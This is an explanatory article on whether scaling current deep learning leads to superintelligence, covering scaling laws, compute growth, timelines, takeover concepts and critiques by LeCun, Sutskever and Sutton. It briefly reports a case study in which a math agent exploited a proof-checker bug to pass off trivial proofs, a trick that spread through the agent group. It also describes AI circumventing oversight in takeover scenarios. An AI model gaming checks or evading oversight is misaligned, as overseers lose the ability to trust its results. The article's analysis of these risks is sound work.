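# Whether scaling current deep learning leads to superintelligence, and how its arrival date affects takeover risk

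## What superintelligence, scaling, timelines and takeover mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, and researchers disagree about how one would come about. Some expect today's deep-learning systems to become superintelligent as companies enlarge and refine them, while others think someone first has to invent a different kind of system. Researchers also disagree about whether an early arrival makes it more or less likely that AI systems take control of the future against human wishes. The two questions are linked because the sooner superintelligence arrives, the less time researchers will have had to replace today's methods. An early superintelligence would therefore probably be closely based on current systems and share their safety advantages and defects.

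### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight. The network learns from examples rather than from hand-written rules. As it processes them, an algorithm measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Training a network with many layers this way is called deep learning. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention picks out the parts of the input that matter most at each step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages by which this process produces a general-purpose model.

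In the first stage, pretraining, developers gather text, and often images and audio, from across the internet, filter it, and train the network to predict what comes next. They usually measure its error with the log loss. If the network gave probability p to the word that followed, its loss on that word is −log p. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. To lower the average loss over billions or trillions of examples, the network has to learn grammar, facts and at least some of the reasoning behind the text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

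Developers then tune the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, they let the model produce outputs and reward the better ones. The reward can come from human preferences, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. Tuning used to take less computation than pretraining. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, says that the stages after general pretraining have started to use as much computation as pretraining, or more.

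After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but developers can still improve a model's answers by letting it use more computation on each one. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model compared a pencil, a candle and coffee beans with the clues and chose the coffee bean. Developers also connect models to software that provides memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The result is an AI agent, which can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

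### Scaling and effective compute

Scaling means improving AI by increasing computation, data and model size without changing the basic method. For most of the past decade this meant bigger pretraining runs, and researchers found that performance improved with size along fairly regular curves, which they call scaling laws. Since early 2025, more of the gains have come from tuning and from using extra computation when models answer questions. Someone who says scaling has slowed may therefore mean only pretraining, while total computation is still growing.

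Algorithms also improve, and forecasters combine that improvement with hardware growth in a single measure called effective compute. Halving the computation an algorithm needs for the same result counts as doubling the hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of effective compute by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for chips that deliver more computation per dollar, 2.5 for rising spending on chips, and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. All three factors are uncertain. One estimate they cite puts the algorithmic factor at 6, which would double the product.

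The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that growth in effective compute depends on how capability is measured. Deciding whether a new algorithm reaches "equal capability" with less computation requires choosing a measure of capability, and different measures can give different growth rates. Effective compute also blurs the line between scaling and invention, because it counts a better algorithm, which is a new idea, though usually a small one, as if it were more chips. A forecast that extrapolates effective compute therefore assumes a steady supply of such ideas.

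### Two readings of "the current paradigm"

In the current paradigm, developers pretrain large neural networks mainly on human-made data, tune them with human feedback and reinforcement learning, and give them extra computation when they answer. People who argue over whether this paradigm is enough for superintelligence often mean different things by it. Some mean only larger language models, built the same way and with weights that stay fixed after training. Others include any large trained network and any incremental changes engineers make to it.

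Suppose a company reaches superintelligence with a transformer that keeps learning after its release. A critic who had said that language models would fail because they cannot learn continually could claim to have been right, and so could an enthusiast who had bet on deep learning. No experiment would have settled their disagreement, because it was about what the word "paradigm" means.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. They report a fairly broad consensus that current methods, unchanged, will not reach even human-level AI, but they class most of the missing pieces as evolutions: near-unlimited context, working memory, continual learning, and training in interactive environments for robust decision-making. They call these evolutions because a large research community already works on them with frontier-scale models. A paradigm shift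 would be a more dramatic break, such as an entirely new architecture or training procedure. Their examples include brain-like chips with spiking neurons, analog computing, and pretraining by reinforcement learning. They think shifts are most likely to come once current methods can't be improved much further, and they consider them close to impossible to forecast.

The distinction between a paradigm shift and the evolution of the current paradigm is useful but imprecise, because it depends on whether a large community works on an idea, and that can change within a year. The DeepMind report lists explicit world models (internal representations of how an environment behaves) among the possible shifts, but shortly afterwards treats robust internal world models as part of the paradigm's evolution. It also counts architectures such as Mamba, which do without the transformer's attention mechanism,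 as evolution. Anyone who claims that the current paradigm will or will not suffice therefore has to say which changes would still count as the same paradigm.

Scaled-up current systems might also fall short of superintelligence themselves but discover the methods that produce it. One of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) thinks it quite plausible that massively scaled-up versions of today's systems could automate all or nearly all AI research, with new paradigms following soon after. Scaling would then have led to superintelligence only indirectly. This matters for safety because the system that finally exceeded human control might work very differently from the systems researchers had studied.

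### AGI and superintelligence as milestones

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans at almost all cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the term to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who proposed it in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, unaware that a writer named Gubrud had already used it. Definitions have varied since, and Genewein and colleagues set a lower bar, the median human on most cognitive tasks. Many expert surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

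*A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to measure how far AI systems are from matching a well-educated adult. It divides general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts psychologists' tests for each. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its 2025 successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe deficits in storing long-term memories. Both models did well in knowledge-heavy domains, so the overall scores hide large differences between domains. Because of this unevenness, a system that reaches AGI by just matching humans at its weakest tasks will be far ahead of them at its strongest.

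Definitions of superintelligence differ more. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses an older one, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The AI Futures Project roughly quantifies this by requiring that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between the system and the best humans be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Genewein and colleagues compare the system with organisations. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. Under this definition, a system made of millions of copies of one model may count as a single superintelligence. A program that is superhuman in only one domain, such as AlphaGo in Go, does not meet any of the three definitions.

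Two narrower milestones matter because they mark the automation of AI research. In the AI Futures Project's current wording, an Automated Coder exists once the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It needs coding ability and what the group calls research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Neither system has to be good at law or medicine, so both could arrive before AGI.

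### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline is the time from now until a stated milestone, and how the milestone is worded can change the estimate by decades. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, covered two milestones that sound nearly equivalent. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task without help, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations.

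What counts as a short timeline is a matter of convention. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on where effort against AI risk does the most good, calls full automation of AI research by the end of 2027 a short timeline, by 2035 a medium one and by 2045 a long one. Forecasts also differ in what they assume about politics. Since mid-2026, the AI Futures Project has given dates that assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, without, for instance, a government slowing it down.

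Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. It could be fast or slow whether it starts soon or much later, so there are four combinations.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline to AGI** | AGI within a few years, then years of gradual progress to superintelligence | AGI within a few years, superintelligence within months of it |
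| **Long timeline to AGI** | AGI after decades, then years of gradual progress to superintelligence | AGI after decades, superintelligence within months of it |

Superintelligence can therefore arrive late even if AGI arrives early. If AGI comes in two years and takeoff lasts ten, superintelligence arrives later than if AGI comes in eight years and takeoff lasts six months. The four cells are also not equally likely. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, short timelines tend to go with fast takeoffs, but one of its forecasters suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast because of a compute overhang. This is a stock of computing power that nobody has yet used for AI, and it could allow a sudden jump once someone does.

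### Takeover and alignment

In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over the future against human wishes. Writers on AI risk more often use the wider term loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies to any scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes passive loss of control, in which competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions to AI until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss of control, of which takeover is the extreme case, AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight.

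Loss of control need not require superintelligence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares rival definitions and finds that some researchers tie loss of control to AI that is more intelligent than humans, whereas the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Many human-level systems acting together and at speed might be capable enough.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Misalignment alone does not produce a takeover, because the system may be too weak to act on its aims, or people may catch it in time. Even with perfect alignment, a small group could use obedient AI to seize power for itself. Forethought treats this kind of human coup as a separate problem from AI takeover.

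### Learning a date and changing it

People arguing about timelines often conflate two questions. One is how worried a forecaster should be about takeover if she learns that superintelligence will arrive in 2029. The other is whether a government would lower the risk of takeover by delaying superintelligence from 2029 to 2034.

Statisticians who study causation have a notation that distinguishes them. The forecaster wants P(takeover | arrival in 2029), the probability of takeover given the news that superintelligence will arrive in 2029. The government wants to compare P(takeover | do(arrival in 2029)) with P(takeover | do(arrival in 2034)), where "do" means that someone acts to make it arrive in that year. News of the date is also evidence about other facts, such as how hard the remaining research problems are and which methods worked, and some of those facts affect the risk of takeover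 independently of the date. A government that moves the date does not make the research problems harder or easier by doing so, but its way of moving the date may have side effects, such as changing which companies or countries lead.

The two answers can therefore differ in size, and even in direction. If a forecaster gives a lower probability of catastrophe for arrival after 2060 than for arrival before 2030, we can use those figures to decide how worried to be once we learn the date, but not to work out how much a delay would reduce the risk.

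Someone deciding how to use their money or working years also needs to consider leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true. Forethought weighs leverage together with the probability of that timeline. For work against takeover, it treats leverage as the reduction in risk that the effort can achieve, multiplied by the value of humanity's future if no takeover occurs. A timeline can carry a very high risk and still offer little leverage if a newcomer could do hardly anything in the time left.

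## The case that scaling current methods leads to superintelligence

In 2016, a year before researchers introduced the transformer, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the consequences of "prosaic AGI", human-level AI built without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Engineers would build it from methods they already had, most likely reinforcement learning, with far more computation and a lot of adjustment. Christiano put the chance of this at more than 10%. He argued that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with programs whose designers needed to understand how thinking works. He wanted safety researchers to prepare for prosaic AGI because they could already begin to study it, though he did not predict that it would arrive.

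Others now hold the stronger view that it will arrive soon. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls them scaling maximalists. They expect more computation and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, and they expect better algorithms to help little by comparison. Superintelligence would follow only if more computation keeps making models more capable, the supply of computation keeps growing, and progress continues past human level.

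### What ten times the computation does to the loss

The most precise evidence that more computation helps comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 transformers on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, mostly the weights that training adjusts. The researchers then fitted one formula to the final losses:

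L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's average log loss, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

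Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and training tokens equally. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so ten times the computation allows about 3.16 times (the square root of ten) as many of each. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the loss formula gives 1.937. A model trained with ten times the computation would have 221 billion parameters, 4.4 trillion training tokens and a predicted loss of 1.865.

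That is a fall of less than 4%. The geometric mean probability that the model assigns to the token that actually came next rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. But no model can get its loss below E, so the avoidable part, the loss above E, is a better guide. It falls by 29%, from 0.247 to 0.175, and a hundred times the computation would roughly halve it. Returns therefore diminish steadily, because each further reduction of the same proportion takes a multiple of the computation needed for the last.

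Using the formula to forecast superintelligence assumes that it holds far beyond the models it was fitted to. Earlier work gives this some support. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues found smooth trends across six orders of magnitude. But that study also shows how extrapolation can mislead. For a tenfold increase in computing budget, it recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the mistake to extrapolating from the early part of training runs. DeepMind's Gopher, built in the same period as the study, had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on about a fifth as many tokens, and it performed worse for the same computation. Hoffmann's constants are also approximate. For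 a model of 67 billion parameters, the fitted formula recommends 4.1 trillion tokens, while another method in the same paper recommends 1.7 trillion.

### Why a lower loss does not say which abilities appear

The loss is an average over all the text a model predicts. A model can lower it by getting better at spelling, the names of minor politicians or algebra, and the formula does not distinguish among these. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. It scored 67% in conceptual physics, compared with Gopher's 49%, but only 32% in college mathematics, compared with Gopher's 37%. It also did worse than Gopher in econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Some of these drops may be due to chance, but nobody could have predicted from the two models' losses which subjects would improve and which would decline.

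Abilities can also seem to arrive suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model has to get every one right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 60%. Genewein and colleagues accept that at least some apparent leaps come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring rather than from real breaks in progress. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* lists inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on certain tasks.

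Defenders of scaling reply that averages are more predictable than single abilities. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Owen that found aggregate performance across many benchmarks to be fairly predictable from computation. This is good evidence for progress on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. The case for superintelligence also requires that rarer abilities, such as original research, improve as the loss falls, or that later training can supply them.

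Later training became more important when the gains from pretraining seemed to fade. After OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, a reply from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, pointed out that developers can also use computation to let a model think for longer, which produces more correct answers, and then train the next model on those answers. The formula above covers only pretraining, and there is no equally established law for what reinforcement learning adds.

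### How long computation can keep growing

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which would multiply it by ten billion over a decade. They get the yearly figure by multiplying the growth rates of three trends and rounding down. If each trend continues for another ten years, the three will contribute very different amounts.

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
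|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.5 | about 58 |
| Spending on computation | 2.5 | about 9,500 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 | about 59,000 |
| All three together | 11.25 | about 32 billion |

Spending is the factor most likely to slow, because it cannot outgrow the economy for long. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If that spending grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach about $2 trillion in 2030 and about $480 trillion in 2036, several times what the world now produces in a year. The full ten-billion-fold increase therefore requires either that AI has already transformed the economy or that the other two factors grow much faster.

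Growth in computation shows little sign of slowing so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. However, OpenAI's plans for data centres imply that its capacity will grow about 2.5 times a year until the end of 2027, down from three times. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow further because bigger projects take longer to build, and because investors prefer to pay for a tenfold expansion and look at the returns before they commit to another.

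The largest training runs also face a limit on how long they can last. Developers have made them about 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for roughly a third of their growth since 2018. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* puts the economic limit at about nine months, which developers would reach around 2027. After that, they would need to add chips faster to maintain the same rate of growth.

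Physical limits look less pressing, at least until 2030. Shah and colleagues draw on a 2024 analysis by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who studied whether a company could train a model in 2030 with 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4. They examined electricity, chip production, data and the time signals take to pass through a very large network, and concluded that none of these would prevent it. The training run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that a company would pay this, since wages make up more than half of the world's income and a company that could automate much of that work would earn enormous sums.

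Genewein and colleagues estimate that even with flat spending, progress in hardware and algorithms would make a fixed AI workload at least four times cheaper each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This calculation treats spending, hardware and algorithms as independent, which they probably are not. Companies that stopped raising their budgets would have fewer researchers and run fewer experiments to improve algorithms. Cheaper computation also does not guarantee new abilities. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether abilities will grow in proportion to effective compute or by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase. In the second case, tenfold growth every year would bring only steady progress.

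### Why progress might continue past human level

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues assume that AI will keep improving at a task after it equals the best human. They call this the "no human ceiling" assumption. One might instead expect current models to level off once they match human work, because they learn mostly from it.

Shah and colleagues first cite tasks at which AI already outperforms the best humans. The best chess program in 2024 was rated 3643, against a human record of 2882, a gap that corresponds to an expected win rate of 98.8%. Programs have also surpassed the best humans at Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins. Shah and colleagues add that AI systems are becoming more general, so they expect superhuman ability to spread to more tasks. They also looked for a principled reason why progress should stop at human level and found none, though they concede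 that this last point is "somewhat anecdotal".

The examples show that human ability is not a natural limit. They are less informative about how to exceed it in general, because a chess program can check whether it has won and can play millions more games, while much of science, business and politics has no such quick and reliable test.

Genewein and colleagues add a theoretical argument based on AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and the approximations can improve with more computation. Pretraining a large network to predict varied data resembles approximating AIXI's prediction step, and developers then add planning. Genewein and colleagues conclude that no known theoretical barrier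 keeps the current paradigm from reaching superintelligence, although they call the argument incomplete. The argument also leaves open how much computation a useful approximation would need. Brute-force versions would need a hopelessly large amount.

Both DeepMind papers define the current paradigm broadly. Shah and colleagues take it to mean scaling up computation and data, using learning and search, and inventing algorithms that do this more efficiently. Their examples of rival paradigms are systems that hardly learn and computer emulations of human brains. They expect the current paradigm to last because companies have invested so much money and training in it, though they admit that rising costs make a cheaper alternative more attractive. Someone could accept all of this and still think that today's language models need several major inventions to reach superintelligence.

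### Four pathways beyond AGI

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which AGI could lead to superintelligence. Several could operate at once, and progress on one could speed up the others.

The most direct route to superintelligence is to keep scaling current methods. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods which exploit computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, a pattern he called the bitter lesson. If thinking is largely a search through possible explanations and plans, more computation allows more search. But even in chess an exhaustive search is impossible, and strong programs depend on good judgement about which moves to examine. Genewein and colleagues therefore think that a single system would in practice need new ideas as well as more computation. Giving today's models more time to think also helps, but their performance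 eventually levels off.

Another pathway is a paradigm shift, which might make AI much more data-efficient or energy-efficient. Because such shifts are hard to forecast, this pathway widens the range of possible outcomes but doesn't support any particular date.

AGI systems could also become superintelligent collectively. A company with one human-level system could run millions of copies, each working faster than a person. The copies could exchange information faster than any human organisation can and share what each had learned. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence, even if no single copy were smarter than a human. This is the strongest form of the claim that computation alone is enough, because it needs no improvement in the underlying system. But it assumes that copies can divide up hard problems and combine their results. Human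 groups benefit from specialisation and varied knowledge, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Nobody yet knows for which kinds of work such a group would greatly outperform its members.

The remaining pathway is recursive improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. They could write better code, design better chips and produce data for their successors, as DeepMind's AlphaZero program did when it learned superhuman chess and Go from its own games. Groups of systems could also specialise and use the resources this saves to expand. Progress accelerates if each improvement in AI brings a more than proportional improvement in the research it can do, and slows if the returns are less than proportional. Genewein and colleagues think either outcome is possible, since there is no historical precedent for estimating the returns.

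### What could slow the pathways down

Besides the cost of growth, Genewein and colleagues discuss six frictions: a shortage of data, limits of neural networks, research that gets harder, a possible inability to form new concepts, the difficulty of evaluating superhuman systems, and deliberate slowdown. They do not claim to know which would halt progress and which would only delay it.

The most immediate concern for scaling is the supply of data. If model size and data grow equally, a millionfold increase in computation requires a thousand times as much text, and good human text may run out this decade. Developers can replace some of it with simulations, records of agents acting in virtual environments, and answers that a model has improved by thinking for longer. But training models on their own unfiltered output can make them worse. How much the shortage slows scaling therefore depends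 on whether developers can check the new data, which is easier in mathematics and programming than in most other fields.

Neural networks trained by current methods may also have defects that scaling cannot remove. Genewein and colleagues mention hallucinations (confident false statements) and prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads takes over its behaviour. Both have become less common with newer models, but Genewein and colleagues do not rule out that eliminating them would require abandoning training on large fixed datasets.

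Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's contributors, argues that models trained on human work may only recombine ideas that people have already formed. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could derive general relativity. If they are right, a system would have to form new concepts from raw observation and test them in the physical world, so the speed of experiments would limit its progress. The thought experiment is suggestive, but nobody has run it at that scale, and human scientists also needed centuries and many instruments to get from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity.

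Training needs a signal that distinguishes better outputs from worse ones, and evaluating outputs becomes harder as systems improve. In a 2026 case study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, which Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers, but they could not stop the others. More computation would have produced more false proofs. Recursive improvement is especially vulnerable to this problem because errors in judging one generation of systems carry over to the next.

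Governments or the public might also deliberately slow AI development, particularly after a serious accident. Competition between companies and between countries makes this less likely. People who expect scaling to lead to superintelligence usually assume that competition will outweigh efforts to slow down, which is a political judgement rather than a technical one.

### The indirect route through AI researchers

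Current methods need not overcome all these obstacles themselves if they produce AI systems that can find what is missing. Genewein and colleagues point out that even systems short of AGI may speed up this search. According to the RAND report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly expects systems that are good at coding and research to help build their successors.

AI researchers could make up for research getting harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. A company with capable AI researchers could multiply their number by 18 within hours by taking computers away from other work. Or it could wait a little over a year for effective compute to grow 18-fold, then run them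 all at the original cost.

This makes the case for scaling much harder to refute. Even if critics are right that language models lack some essential ability, superintelligence could still arrive early if the models helped to find a design that has it. The argument now assumes that current methods can produce systems that are good researchers, which is a weaker assumption than that they can produce superintelligence, but still a strong one. AI systems already write research code and have found new algorithms, but a computer can score each attempt at these tasks. Recognising that an approach is mistaken and choosing a better one may require abilities that critics say the models lack.

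AI researchers would also need computation for experiments, which would leave less for running the researchers themselves. Small experiments need little computation and finish quickly, so thousands of AI researchers could quickly improve methods whose benefits show up in small models. But the value of some ideas may become clear only in a full-sized training run that lasts for months. If the missing idea is one of these, extra researchers could propose more candidates, but they would still have to wait for the full-sized runs to find out which one works.

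## The case that new ideas are needed first

Many AI researchers doubt that larger versions of today's systems would reach even AGI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey with 475 respondents, most of them academics. 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The result is old for such a fast-moving field, and it doesn't show what respondents thought was missing. Someone who thought language models needed one modest addition could have given the same answer as someone who thought researchers would have to start from scratch.

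The best-known sceptics are more specific, but they name different gaps, and some of them reject each other's remedies.

### Predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks language models lack an adequate world model, which would predict what an action would change. He left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build such models. He repeated the argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026, in a speech covered by IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has a car that can drive itself anywhere, in all conditions. He argued that predicting the next word works well in coding and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much less predictable.

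His position has hardly changed. Before leaving Meta, he said that scaling language models would not be enough for human-level AI, according to Transformer's survey of the alternatives, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers language models a dead end.

LeCun's proposed design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A video generator tries to predict every pixel of the next frame, including details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. A JEPA system predicts a compressed description of the frame instead. For a version that takes actions into account, we can write the training error as

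error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Here x is what the system observes now, a is an action, and y is what it observes afterwards. The encoder E turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the predictor P estimates y's list from x's list and the action. Training has to prevent E from giving every observation the same list, which would make the error zero without the system learning anything. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in the predictor and picks one whose predicted result is close to the list for its goal. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command.

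The objection that a system "lacks a world model" is too vague to test. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board, which is a world model by some definitions. A better standard, suggested by LeCun's driving example, is how much experience a system needs before it can act competently in an unfamiliar physical setting. A general-purpose system would close the gap with humans if it learned to drive in about the 50 hours of supervised practice that Florida requires of teenagers, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Waymo may not have needed all those miles and a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see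 and move.

Even if LeCun is right, language models may still lead to superintelligence indirectly, by doing AI research. Much of that research is coding and mathematics, which he concedes they can do. To rule this out, he would need to show that finding better learning algorithms requires understanding the physical world.

### Learning new skills from little practice

Ilya Sutskever thinks that current models generalise poorly. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared a student who becomes one of the best at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice with one who does well after only 100 hours. He expected the second student to have the better career, and he thought today's models were like a more extreme version of the first. Developers train them on so many problems of a given type that their scores on those problems are a poor guide to how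 well they will do on others.

In the same interview, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that the field had returned to research, "just with big computers". His view, or at least his emphasis, has since shifted a little. According to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, the chip maker Nvidia agreed in July 2026 to invest a reported $5 billion in his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), and to give it about ten times as much computation. Sutskever announced that SSI had research worth scaling. He had opposed only scaling the present recipe. But SSI has kept its method secret, so outsiders can't judge whether it generalises better or how far it departs from language models.

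"Generalises poorly" can mean that a model does badly on tasks unlike its training data, or that it needs far more examples than a person to learn something new. The second is easier to measure. Researchers could invent a programming language or a complicated game after a model's training has ended, then give the model and human beginners the same lessons and the same hours of practice. If the model kept up with the humans across many such languages and games, without its developers preparing special training for each, it would have closed Sutskever's gap. A high score on more competition problems would be much weaker evidence of that.

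### Learning after release

Richard Sutton's objection is surprising because people who expect scaling to succeed often cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson". In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of that lesson, because they made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation but depend on a finite supply of human-written text. His main objection was that "the weights never change" once a model is in use, and he asked how anyone could call a system an expert if it no longer learns.

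Sutton's reasoning rests on what he and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to whichever part of the world it is in. Javed argued that generating more training data doesn't solve the problem, because people have to decide what data to generate. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Engineers would have to understand the task well enough to simulate it before they could generate the data, but not if the drone learned from its own flights.

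Developers can already update a model while people use it, but a naive update on a single new example damages what the model knew before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The coding company Cursor gets around this by collecting data from many users and training on it in large batches. That is no help to a single user who wants to teach a model something specific. Sutton considers forgetting curable. In ordinary training, each weight w changes by

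change in w = −s × (slope of the error with respect to w)

where the step size s is usually set by a rule that the designers choose. Sutton wants the system to learn a separate step size for every weight, so that most weights, which hold established knowledge, barely move when a new example arrives. He would also keep adding fresh units with random weights, because a network gradually uses up the variety it started with. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch this way, since the model has to learn how to learn at the same time as it learns facts.

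*The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a 2025 talk in which Sutton presented his full design, also calls for planning and for concepts that the agent creates itself. An agent would notice a useful feature of its situation, set itself the task of bringing that feature about, learn a skill that does so, learn to predict what the skill leads to, and plan with those predictions. In a July 2026 speech, reported by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, he said that nobody could build this yet and that AGI might take another five, ten or even twenty years. He also criticised the common idea of a world model as a low-level physics simulator, and said that a proper model should be able to answer a question such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?"

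Sutton's view seems to have hardened. When he founded his company, Oak Lab, he called current deep learning "weak and inefficient", and in June he had argued that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own output, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. He makes an exception for games and formal mathematics, where the rules determine exactly what each move does. DeepMind's MuZero learned a model and planned with it in chess, Go and Atari games in 2019, so Sutton overstated his case when he told Sequoia Capital that no system in the field does this. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on concepts that the system has discovered itself, which is easier to defend.

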